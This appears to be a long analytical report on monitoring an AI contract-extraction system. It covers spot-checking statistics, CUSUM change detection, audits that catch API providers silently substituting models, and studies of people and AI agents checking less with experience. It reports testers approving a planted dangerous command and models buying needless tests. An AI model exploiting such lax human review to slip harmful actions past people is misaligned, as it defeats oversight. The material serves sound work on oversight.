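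### A fixed set of test contracts

Suppose the office takes 100 contracts it has already checked, stores the right answers and the system's own answers, and sends the contracts through the system again every Monday. A short program compares the dates and amounts, so staff only look at answers that differ. Because the contracts never change, a lasting difference in the answers suggests that the system has changed. For the same reason, the test doesn't cover new kinds of contract, so its results could stay perfect while the system made mistakes on the contracts of a competitor the company had just bought.

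Some answers will differ by chance, as they did when Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither the Chen study nor similar ones state how small a change their measurements could detect. The office can work this out for its own test. Suppose it runs the set several times in the first week and finds that about 3 answers in 100 differ between runs. If it sets an alarm at 8 or more differences, an unchanged system will trigger it in about 1% of runs, or roughly once every two years if the office runs the set every Monday. A system that now answers 10% of the contracts differently will trigger it in 79% of runs.

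A single overall score can hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one hosted model's answers in June and August, when the model's name was supposed to fix the version. One measured bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. The office should therefore count differences in dates, amounts and obligations separately.

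*RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, proposes comparing an old and a new version by the share of test requests on which they choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. With this measure the office would notice a system that had started to leave fields blank, but not one that had started to fill in wrong dates, so *RADE* pairs it with a score for correctness. It also recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set. The office already has fresh cases, because every spot check produces a recent contract with a known right answer.

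The test contracts also have to go through the same software and settings as the real ones. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that users resumed after a break, so a test that always opened a new session would have missed it.

### Adding up the spot checks

An office that handles 25 contracts a day and checks a tenth of them gets two or three results a day. Under Dodge's plan, one error among them sends the office back to full checking. At a 1% error rate, that causes a false alarm about every 100 checks. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, requires stronger evidence than a single error. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for yes-or-no results that can detect a rise in a hospital's failure rate.

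The office chooses a normal error rate, here 1%, and a bad one that it wants to detect, here 10%. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and changes after each check:

- An error is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30.
- A clean check is slightly less likely at 10% than at 1% (0.90 against 0.99), so it subtracts 0.095.
- If the total would fall below zero, the office sets it to zero.
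- If the total reaches 4, the office treats the error rate as having risen.

Suppose the total is zero when the office finds an error, which raises it to 2.30. Four clean checks lower it to 1.92, and a second error raises it to 4.22, which sets off the alarm. Two errors set off the alarm if at most six clean checks separate them. With ten clean checks in between, the total reaches only 3.65, and it takes a third error within about the next 20 clean checks to set off the alarm. After a single error, 25 clean checks return the total to zero.

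The total is the logarithm of how much better a 10% error rate explains the recent results than a 1% rate does. An alarm at 4 means the 10% rate explains them at least 55 times better. The floor at zero stops a long good record from hiding a change. Without it, 200 clean checks would lower the total to −19, and it would take more than eight extra errors to bring it back to zero.

A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. For the office, the trade-off looks like this:

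| Alarm level | Average checks between false alarms at 1% | Average checks to detect a rise to 10% | Contracts to detect it if the office checks a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (any error) | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 26 | 260 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 41 | 410 |

At a 10% error rate the total rises by an average of 0.144 per check, so it takes about 28 checks to climb from 0 to an alarm level of 4, close to the exact delay of 26. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general rule that, when false alarms are rare, the delay is about the logarithm of the time between them divided by the average rise per check. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore takes only about 16 more checks. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), George Moustakides proved that, for a given average time between false alarms, no test has a shorter worst-case delay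 than CUSUM.

*Non-Bayesian Quickest Detection with Stochastic Sample Right Constraints* (2013) shows that when observations arrive only a fraction p of the time, the delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to 1/p. If the office checks 10% of contracts, 26 checks take 260 contracts, or about ten working days. The office accepts about 235 of those contracts unchecked, and about 23 of the unchecked contracts are wrong. It loses around 20 hours more than it would have with full checking.

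With the office's figures, and about 35 contracts of full checking per false alarm, CUSUM is a better rule than returning to full checking after any error if changes happen less than about once every 6,000 contracts.

The office can also spot-check a tenth of contracts while the total is zero and check every contract while it is above zero. This cuts the average delay from 260 contracts to about 125, and raises the share of contracts checked in normal times only from 10% to about 12%. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) names a 2013 procedure by Banerjee and Veeravalli as a close precedent for controlling observations in this way.

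The test works best for changes near the size the office chose. A jump to 20% takes 11 checks to detect. A rise from 1% to 4% takes about 100 checks, spread over 1,000 contracts, but 4% is still below the break-even rate, so the delay does little harm. Clustered errors are a bigger problem. If one supplier's odd template produces three wrong contracts in a week, the alarm will go off even though the system hasn't changed. The office should look at which contracts failed before it concludes that the system has changed.

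A common shortcut is to compare recent results with an earlier baseline after every check, using an ordinary 5% significance test, but this produces many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried it on streams of scores that hadn't changed and got false alarms on 75% of them with one dataset and 67% with another. Each test has only a small chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests. A sequential test designed for repeated looks, run on a fixed set of items, gave false alarms on about 3%. The study looked at changes in an AI judge that scored other systems' output. The same problem can affect an office that uses a second AI model to help with checks, because a checker that becomes more lenient makes the error rate appear to fall. Slipping a few contracts with known errors into the checker's pile would expose this.

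A second model can also speed up detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) added an AI model's labels to a limited number of human ones, in a test where the monitored system began receiving harder questions partway through. The combined labels raised the alarm sooner than human labels alone and kept false alarms below the method's 15% limit. The alarm came sooner when the labelling model was better.

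### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Several research groups have built tests that don't require knowing the right answers. The tests check whether a model's answers still come from the same distribution as before, or from the same distribution as a trusted copy's. Most of this work concerns endpoints, meaning one company's API service for one model. Many companies sell access to the same publicly released models, and they have reasons to serve something cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a company might substitute without telling customers: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy (one that stores its numbers less precisely to save computing), a model from another family, or a version with extra training.

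Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same 25 prompts to two sources, about ten times each, and measured how closely the answers matched, position by position. If answers from the same source match each other better than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. They compared the gap between these two levels of matching with the gaps that arise by chance when both samples come from one model. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected the mildest kind of quantization much less often.

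They then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that didn't match the models Meta had released, and some differed from the original as much as a different model would. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

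An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when repeated every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made the test about a thousand times cheaper by sending only the letter "x" and asking for a single token in reply. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely replies, averaged over repeated requests, rather than the token itself. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. On a benchmark of small deliberate changes, the cheaper test scored 0.915 and the older one 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach return these probabilities.

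They used it to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were on models with public weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

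Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes without needing probabilities by finding prompts on which two replies are almost exactly tied for first place. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the replies disappears. Five such prompts, asked three times each, were enough for good detection. They found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. On an earlier group of 53, they saw eight lasting changes in 23 days. One of these occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different, larger one, according to the company's public changelog. Users who hadn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

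These counts are the best available evidence of how often an office should expect a change. The 37 changes came from about 43 years of combined monitoring, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. At 25 contracts a day, that is one change in about 7,300 contracts. The second study's rate is about 2.4 a year, but that study covered mostly cheap endpoints over a short period. The office's guess of one change in 2,000 contracts would mean about three a year, which is rather high for the model alone. If 7,300 is right, the office's best spot-checking fraction falls from about 10% to 5%. But many of the detected changes may have done no harm, and neither study counted changes to an app's settings or to the office's own contracts.

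Some endpoints change too often to build up a record. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes by sending 800 very short requests per round, comparing the answers with a baseline, and accumulating the evidence across rounds. In controlled trials, the test detected a new model, a new version, different software or quantization in the next round, but it took 18 rounds to detect a small change in the randomness setting. On live services, one provider of the Kimi K2 model appeared to change in nearly every round, while the endpoint run by the model's developer never did. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

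A provider could also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this when the auditor can download the real model's weights. The auditor scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the real model had written it. Honest differences in settings shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for a common shift before counting the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, it detected substitution on a tenth of them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged no more than 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. Older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences, never detected substitution at that rate. Even with 400 requests, *API-TAIL* did not detect the substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform to ordinary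 requests.

Resellers are a worse risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three such services, 11 failed a test of which model was answering. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a gap in accuracy shows that the service doesn't reproduce the official model, but doesn't identify the cause. A failed identity test is evidence of substitution, but doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

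None of these tests measures the office's error rate. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far two endpoints' answers differed and how far their accuracy on coding tasks differed. Tests designed to catch fraud may also miss changes that matter to the office. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is designed not to flag a small change in the randomness setting, but a provider's change of default settings could easily affect the office's contracts. An alarm from any of these tests therefore justifies rerunning the 100 test contracts but is not enough reason to discard the record.

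### How much of the old record to count

Once the office knows or suspects that something has changed, it has to decide what its earlier checks are still worth. Suppose it has made 200 checks and found 2 errors, and began with its usual prior, Beta(1,9). As with a colleague's record, it can shrink both counts and carry over only a share:

| Share of the record kept | Belief | Estimated error rate |
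|---|---|---|
| All | Beta(3,207) | 1.4% |
| Half | Beta(2,108) | 1.8% |
| A tenth | Beta(1.2,28.8) | 4.0% |
| 6.25% | Beta(1.125,21.375) | 5.0% |
| None | Beta(1,9) | 10% |

If the office keeps less than about 6% of this record, or about 12 checks, its estimate rises above the 5% break-even rate and it should go back to checking everything. With a record five times as long and the same share of errors, that would happen only if the office kept less than 1.25%. So the decision isn't very sensitive to the exact share. An office that thinks its old checks are worth more than a dozen new ones can keep accepting contracts for now, though with many contracts left it would still gain from checking a new batch.

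The office can also consider the probability r that the system has changed completely. If it has, the old record is irrelevant and the estimate is 10%. If it hasn't, the estimate is 1.4%. The combined estimate is 10% × r + 1.4% × (1 − r), which reaches 5% when r is about 42%. If r is lower, the office can keep accepting.

The first office, which keeps a tenth of its record, and the second, which believes there is a 30% chance of a complete change, both estimate an error rate of 4.0%. If the next check finds an error, the first office's estimate rises to 7.1%. The second's rises to 14%, because the error also raises its probability of a complete change from 30% to 75%. If the next 20 checks are clean, the first office's estimate falls to 2.4% and the second's to 1.6%. Using a probability suits a fault that either affected the office or didn't, like the routing error that sent some Claude requests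 to the wrong servers. Keeping a share of the record suits a new version that certainly differs from the old one, but probably not by much.

The test set can supply the probability that the system has changed. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of a change in any given week is about 1.7%. Suppose the Monday run shows 8 or more differences. This happens 1% of the time with an unchanged system and 79% of the time with one that answers a tenth of contracts differently, so the chance that the system has changed is about 56%. That is above the 42% threshold for an office that fears a complete change. Running the set again the same day should largely settle whether the system has changed. If the second run also shows 8 or more differences, the chance rises to about 99%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to about 21%.

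### Forgetting a little all the time

The office could instead give old results gradually less weight, without deciding whether a change has happened. After every check, it would multiply its counts of errors and clean results by 0.99 and then add the new result. A result counts half as much after 69 checks, and the whole record never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 checks.

With a steady 1% error rate, the office's estimate settles at about 1.8%. If the rate then jumps to 10%, the estimate passes 5% after about 49 more checks. It would take about 150 if the office kept all 200 of its old checks at full weight, while CUSUM takes 26. Forgetting needs no alarm, but it reacts more slowly than a test designed to detect a change, and it discards useful evidence when nothing has changed. With a memory of 100 checks and this prior, the estimate also can't fall below 0.9%, however reliable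 the system is, so the method is unsuitable for work with a lower break-even rate.

A system can change while nobody is checking it, so an office that spot-checks a tenth of its contracts would do better to discount its record with every contract than with every check. Multiplying the weight of past results by 0.999 per contract comes to about the same rate as 0.99 per check. If the office discounted only at checks, the record for a kind of contract that nobody had checked for a year would keep its full weight.

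Bandit researchers have worked on the same problem for machines whose payoffs change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows why methods designed for fixed payoffs do badly here. They very rarely try the arms that look worse, which is efficient as long as nothing changes, but they take a very long time to notice when one of those arms becomes the best. The paper studies fading old results by a constant factor and using only the most recent results, known as a sliding window. Both methods come close to the best possible regret in the worst case.

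*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) gives a formula for the fading factor, 1 − √(changes/rounds)/4. A factor of 0.99 fits one change in 625 rounds. For one change in 2,000 rounds, the formula gives 0.994, a memory of about 180 rounds. The office can't choose the factor well if it doesn't know how often changes come. Choosing the length of a sliding window is also difficult, because a short window discards useful results and a long one keeps misleading results from before the change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length makes regret grow as slowly as it could, even if there is at most one change.

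The alternative is to test for changes and restart the estimates after finding one. In *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) ran a CUSUM test on each arm's payoffs and restarted the estimates after an alarm. Their method reduced regret on simulated payoffs and on click rates for Yahoo web pages. The office sees no payoff when it accepts a contract, so both fading and restarting depend on its spot checks and test set.

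### When the developer announces an update

With notice, the office can collect evidence about the new version before relying on it.

1. It runs the new version on the 100 test contracts and on a few dozen recently checked ones, through the same software it uses for real work. Staff read every answer that differs from the old version's.
2. It starts a new record from those results. They are real checks of the new version, and the office already has the right answers. With one error in the 100 test contracts, the estimate is 2/110, or 1.8%, before the office counts any of the old record. It should give the results less weight if it originally chose the contracts because the old version had got them right, because those are probably easier than average.
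3. For kinds of contract that the test set doesn't cover, it carries over a share of the old record. Half might be reasonable for a minor revision, and nothing for a new generation of model. If the estimate for a kind comes out above 5%, the office checks every contract of that kind until the estimate falls well below it again.
4. It keeps using the old version until it has finished these steps, if the developer allows this, and logs the date of the switch. It resets the CUSUM total to zero and spot-checks twice as many contracts as usual for the first few weeks, because conditions in live work can bring out faults that a test set misses. For 250 contracts, the extra checks lose about an hour and a half on balance if nothing is wrong.

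### When the office suspects a silent update

The suspicion might come from a CUSUM alarm, a bad Monday run, a supplier's complaint or a wave of reports from other users. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review, a fallback and suspending a feature. Full checking gives the office human review of everything, and doing it briefly takes little extra time. A day of full checking wastes about 100 minutes if the alarm is false and the true error rate is still 1%, but saves about 125 minutes if the rate has reached 10%.

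The office therefore checks everything for a day or two while it reruns the test set, twice if the first result is unclear. It also reads the developer's changelog and status page. What it does next depends on the two kinds of evidence:

| Test answers | Errors in live work | Likely explanation | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Up | The system changed | Start again from the prior, and add the new version's results on the test set |
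| Changed | Not up | The system changed, perhaps harmlessly | Keep a share and spot-check more |
| Same | Up | The work changed, or errors clustered | Keep the record for familiar contracts and start a new one for the new kind |
| Same | Not up | Probably a false alarm | Keep all of it |

If errors have gone up, the office also has to deal with contracts it accepted before the alarm. The last check at which the CUSUM total stood at zero gives a rough date for the change, usually too late. At a 10% error rate and 10% sampling, the first error takes an average of 100 contracts to appear in a spot check, and the total stays at zero until then. It is safer to recheck accepted contracts backwards from the alarm until a long run has no errors. In the average case, rechecking the 235 unchecked contracts takes about 20 hours, and leaving them alone would lose the office about 39 hours.

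Developers sometimes reverse a change, as Anthropic did with its default effort setting in April 2026. If the test answers then go back to what they were, the office can restore the old record. It should keep the checks from the affected weeks in a separate record, in case the same fault comes back.

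## Whether people reduce checking as the theory says

The office in the running example checks less only when its record justifies it. Several studies published in 2026 found that people who use AI systems at work also check less as they gain experience. This decline doesn't by itself show that people are learning, because boredom can also make them check less after a long run without errors. We could tell learning from habit by looking at how often the system was wrong and whether people start checking again when they have a reason to.

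### Reviewers of AI-written code

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people propose changes to a project through pull requests, which other members review before the changes go in. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over seven months in 2025.

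Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by how many each person had already done and split them into ten groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. The share on which they formally asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and in the remaining reviews they only left comments. Comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest. Reviewers still withheld approval in more than half of the latest group's reviews, so they had loosened their checking but not stopped it.

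Yu and colleagues think habit explains the change better than learning does. Their main evidence is that reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

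They also looked at two other explanations. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter, so easier reviews probably weren't the cause. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything either. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This comparison pools reviewers each month and doesn't follow the same people over time.

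The main weakness, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. If the code had fewer faults by the summer, reviewers who were as careful as before would have approved more of it and commented less. Better code would also produce the correlation between approvals and comments. Similarly, approval of human code could have fallen because agents took over the simple fixes and left people to submit the difficult changes.

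One result does count against better code as the explanation. If approval rose because the agents improved, it should rise with the date. But when Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. The result is fragile because a person's review count and the date rise together, and the typical reviewer in the study wrote only 17 reviews.

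The argument about comments also assumes that a learner keeps inspecting as closely as before, but under the theory a learner has good reason to inspect less. In Lijo's model, for example, the best amount of time to spend on a draft falls as the error rate falls, so a decline in effort could come from learning as well as from habit.

Workload is a third possibility. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. The longer the queue, the more valuable the work that an hour of checking displaces. If the office's time became twice as valuable while the loss from an error stayed the same, its break-even error rate would double from 5% to 10%, and it should check less even though it had learned nothing new. The study is good evidence that reviewers loosened their checking with experience,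 but we can't tell from it how much of that change was justified.

### From approving each step to watching for trouble

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it takes an action such as running a command, but users can turn on full auto-approval to let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

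Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool run and step in when something goes wrong.

To test this roughly, suppose that interruptions depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and that both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt in about 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others. That difference is very large, and if the true one is smaller, experienced users must also be interrupting more often within each kind of session, perhaps because they notice more or attempt harder work.

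Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of checking. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. So more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people caught more errors.

Anthropic lists several other explanations. The tool asks for approval by default, so some people may only be changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more steering. Selection could matter as well. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

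The mix of work also changed. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. People might reasonably supervise a data summary differently from a repair, so a trend in supervision over those months could reflect changes in the work as much as changes in people. The follow-up also suggests that people kept more control over goals than methods, since they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

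The best evidence that people check less partly because their trust is justified comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Unlike the code-review study, this data includes measures of both quality and oversight. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the staff build the product.

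Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the February study advises against rules that would require people to approve every action. The figures may well be right, but the most favourable reading of them also suits the company's commercial interests.

Watching for trouble works better where errors are easy to notice. Software errors often are, because a program crashes or fails a test, and Anthropic notes that this makes coding unusually easy to supervise. Most wrong terms in the office's database give no such sign, so switching from checking to watching would give up most of the protection that checking provides.

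### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that directly tested whether people read the steps they approve. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

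The announcement argues for replacing permission requests with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. People whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. And testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start, which would explain part of the drop even if no one became less careful.

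Still, learning does little to justify a decline like this one. Suppose that reading a command takes 10 seconds and that a destructive one would waste a day's work. Reading is then worthwhile if more than about one command in 2,900 is dangerous. After 50 harmless commands in a row, a user can conclude only that the rate is probably below 6%, and would need about 8,600 to conclude that it is probably below one in 2,900. A user who stops reading after 50 has therefore stopped far too early. Most of the problem was there from the start, though, since five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

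The same announcement also reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, because nearly all commands are harmless. The much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people check where they expect to disagree, as a learner would.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. This resembles the theory's advice to reduce checking separately for each kind of work. But many of the rules cover any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. Users who write a rule like this because small, harmless scripts have run without trouble also stop checking dangerous ones, just as the office could miss problems in its unusual contracts because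 its standard ones were fine.

### AI systems as checkers

Researchers can control an AI checker's history far more tightly than a person's. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026; not the Chen of the ChatGPT study) had groups of four agents play a series of escape games. Each agent knew the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the group escaped when one agent submitted all four correct answers. An agent could pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submitted a wrong answer died, and if nobody submitted anything in a round, one agent died at random. Three agents ran the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a schedule.

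To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
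| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than the same models did without memory. The two smaller models cut back much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

Chen writes that a single early failure largely prevents this reduction. Among the four larger models, the figures support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept checking as often as if it had no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked exactly as little as it did with a perfect partner, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about three-quarters of its reduction, and GPT-5.1 kept about two-thirds. A partial reduction is roughly what a good learner would show, because one failure followed by ten correct games is a fairly good record.

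The models also checked more when a reliable partner started making mistakes. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when the partner never failed.

Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures four games apart. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, about 2.1 per game for Sonnet and 2.2 to 2.3 for Opus. Chen takes the effect of the failures' timing as a sign that the models weren't simply counting evidence. A good learner, like the CUSUM test, would be more suspicious after a cluster of failures. But that suspicion should fade over a long run of correct answers, and here much of it remained.

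The experiments were small, with five runs for each model with the reliable partner and ten with each pattern of failures. The counts include checks on the other copies of the same model as well as on the scripted partner. The game also had a heavy penalty for hesitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the worst, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. The same caution might have been fine if waiting were harmless.

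A model can check less and still not check the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about relying on, testing or helping an imperfect partner. They specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each step and compare the models' choices with it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios, or 97%. The other six models did so in 57% to 82% of scenarios.

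In one set of 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test part of the partner's work before starting. Testing wasn't worth the price in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 wasted tests could not have improved any later decision. In one scenario, all the models except GPT-5.6 Sol paid 0.30 for a test that would save only 0.046 on average. Testing was worthwhile in the other 42 scenarios, but Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it in eight of them.

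Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when they could learn how good a partner was through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more at first but gave them this information. In one, a model could book the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Booking both was slightly cheaper at first, but the model would then learn only that at least one route had worked. Haiku took the immediate saving in all 15 scenarios and Sonnet in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the more informative move.

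For seven of these scenarios, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the model could buy the information as an explicit audit. Claude Sonnet 5 passed up the chance to learn through ordinary work in all seven, but bought the audit every time. An office that used such a model as its checker could get many needless tests and still miss what it could learn from daily work. The benchmark is artificial, with one attempt per scenario, and a real office would have to estimate the probabilities that Chu and Huang supplied.

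### Whether less checking weakens the checker

Besides catching errors and showing how reliable a system is, checking might keep the checker in practice. If so, an office that stops checking for a year may be worse at it when it starts again.

Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, which supplied the formula for combining a stated reliability with observed results, is mainly about this third kind of value. It describes people who use an AI assistant to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They strengthen their memory of the relevant rule each time they apply it themselves, for example by asking whether a trial studied the same sort of people the claim is about. The memory fades between uses. Copying the assistant's answer and then reading an explanation strengthens it much less. People would therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one that sometimes errs,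 because they would check it less.

*Verification Learning Theory* includes simulations of three weekly practice sessions and a test 90 days later without the assistant. Simulated users checked 16% of claims when told that the assistant was always right, and 57% when it made errors at a known rate. The second group scored about 3.6 percentage points higher on the test. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions, and Trattner says that the simulations aren't evidence about people.

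The theory also doesn't cover the office's situation. The model assumes that a correct explanation from another source follows every answer, but the office never gets one for a contract it accepts unchecked. Trattner also leaves open what happens to skills people already have, which is the office's main worry.

The evidence that AI assistance can weaken skills is suggestive and comes from other kinds of work. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. In another randomised experiment, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. They failed to learn, but the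 result doesn't show that they lost skills. A preprint reports a similar effect in programming.

Two further studies come closer to testing for a loss of existing ability. One is an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. The other followed people who discussed claims with an AI for a month and found that their unaided judgement got worse, but it had no comparison group. Neither study can rule out other causes as well as an experiment could.

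Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the effect applies to people who supervise AI agents. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They also report that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their position paper reviews other people's research, much of which concerns writing, medicine or general critical thinking rather than checking.

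Anthropic's follow-up study suggests that expertise helps when a session runs into trouble. It found firm evidence of success in 15% of troubled sessions with expert users and 4% of those with novices. Novices also abandoned 19% of such sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But the software rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well people checked during the session, regardless of what they knew beforehand.

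A rough calculation shows how much a loss of skill could matter to the office. If staff spot-check a tenth of contracts and catch every error in those they check, about nine wrong contracts get through after a change before they find one. If a year of light checking has reduced their catch rate to 60%, nearly 16 get through. At the earlier figure of 75 minutes of net loss per missed error, the extra misses lose the office about 500 minutes per change. With one change in every 2,000 contracts, or roughly every four months, the office could justify about two hours of practice a month to prevent the loss of skill. It could justify more if it also counted the errors that rusty staff would miss after full checking resumed.

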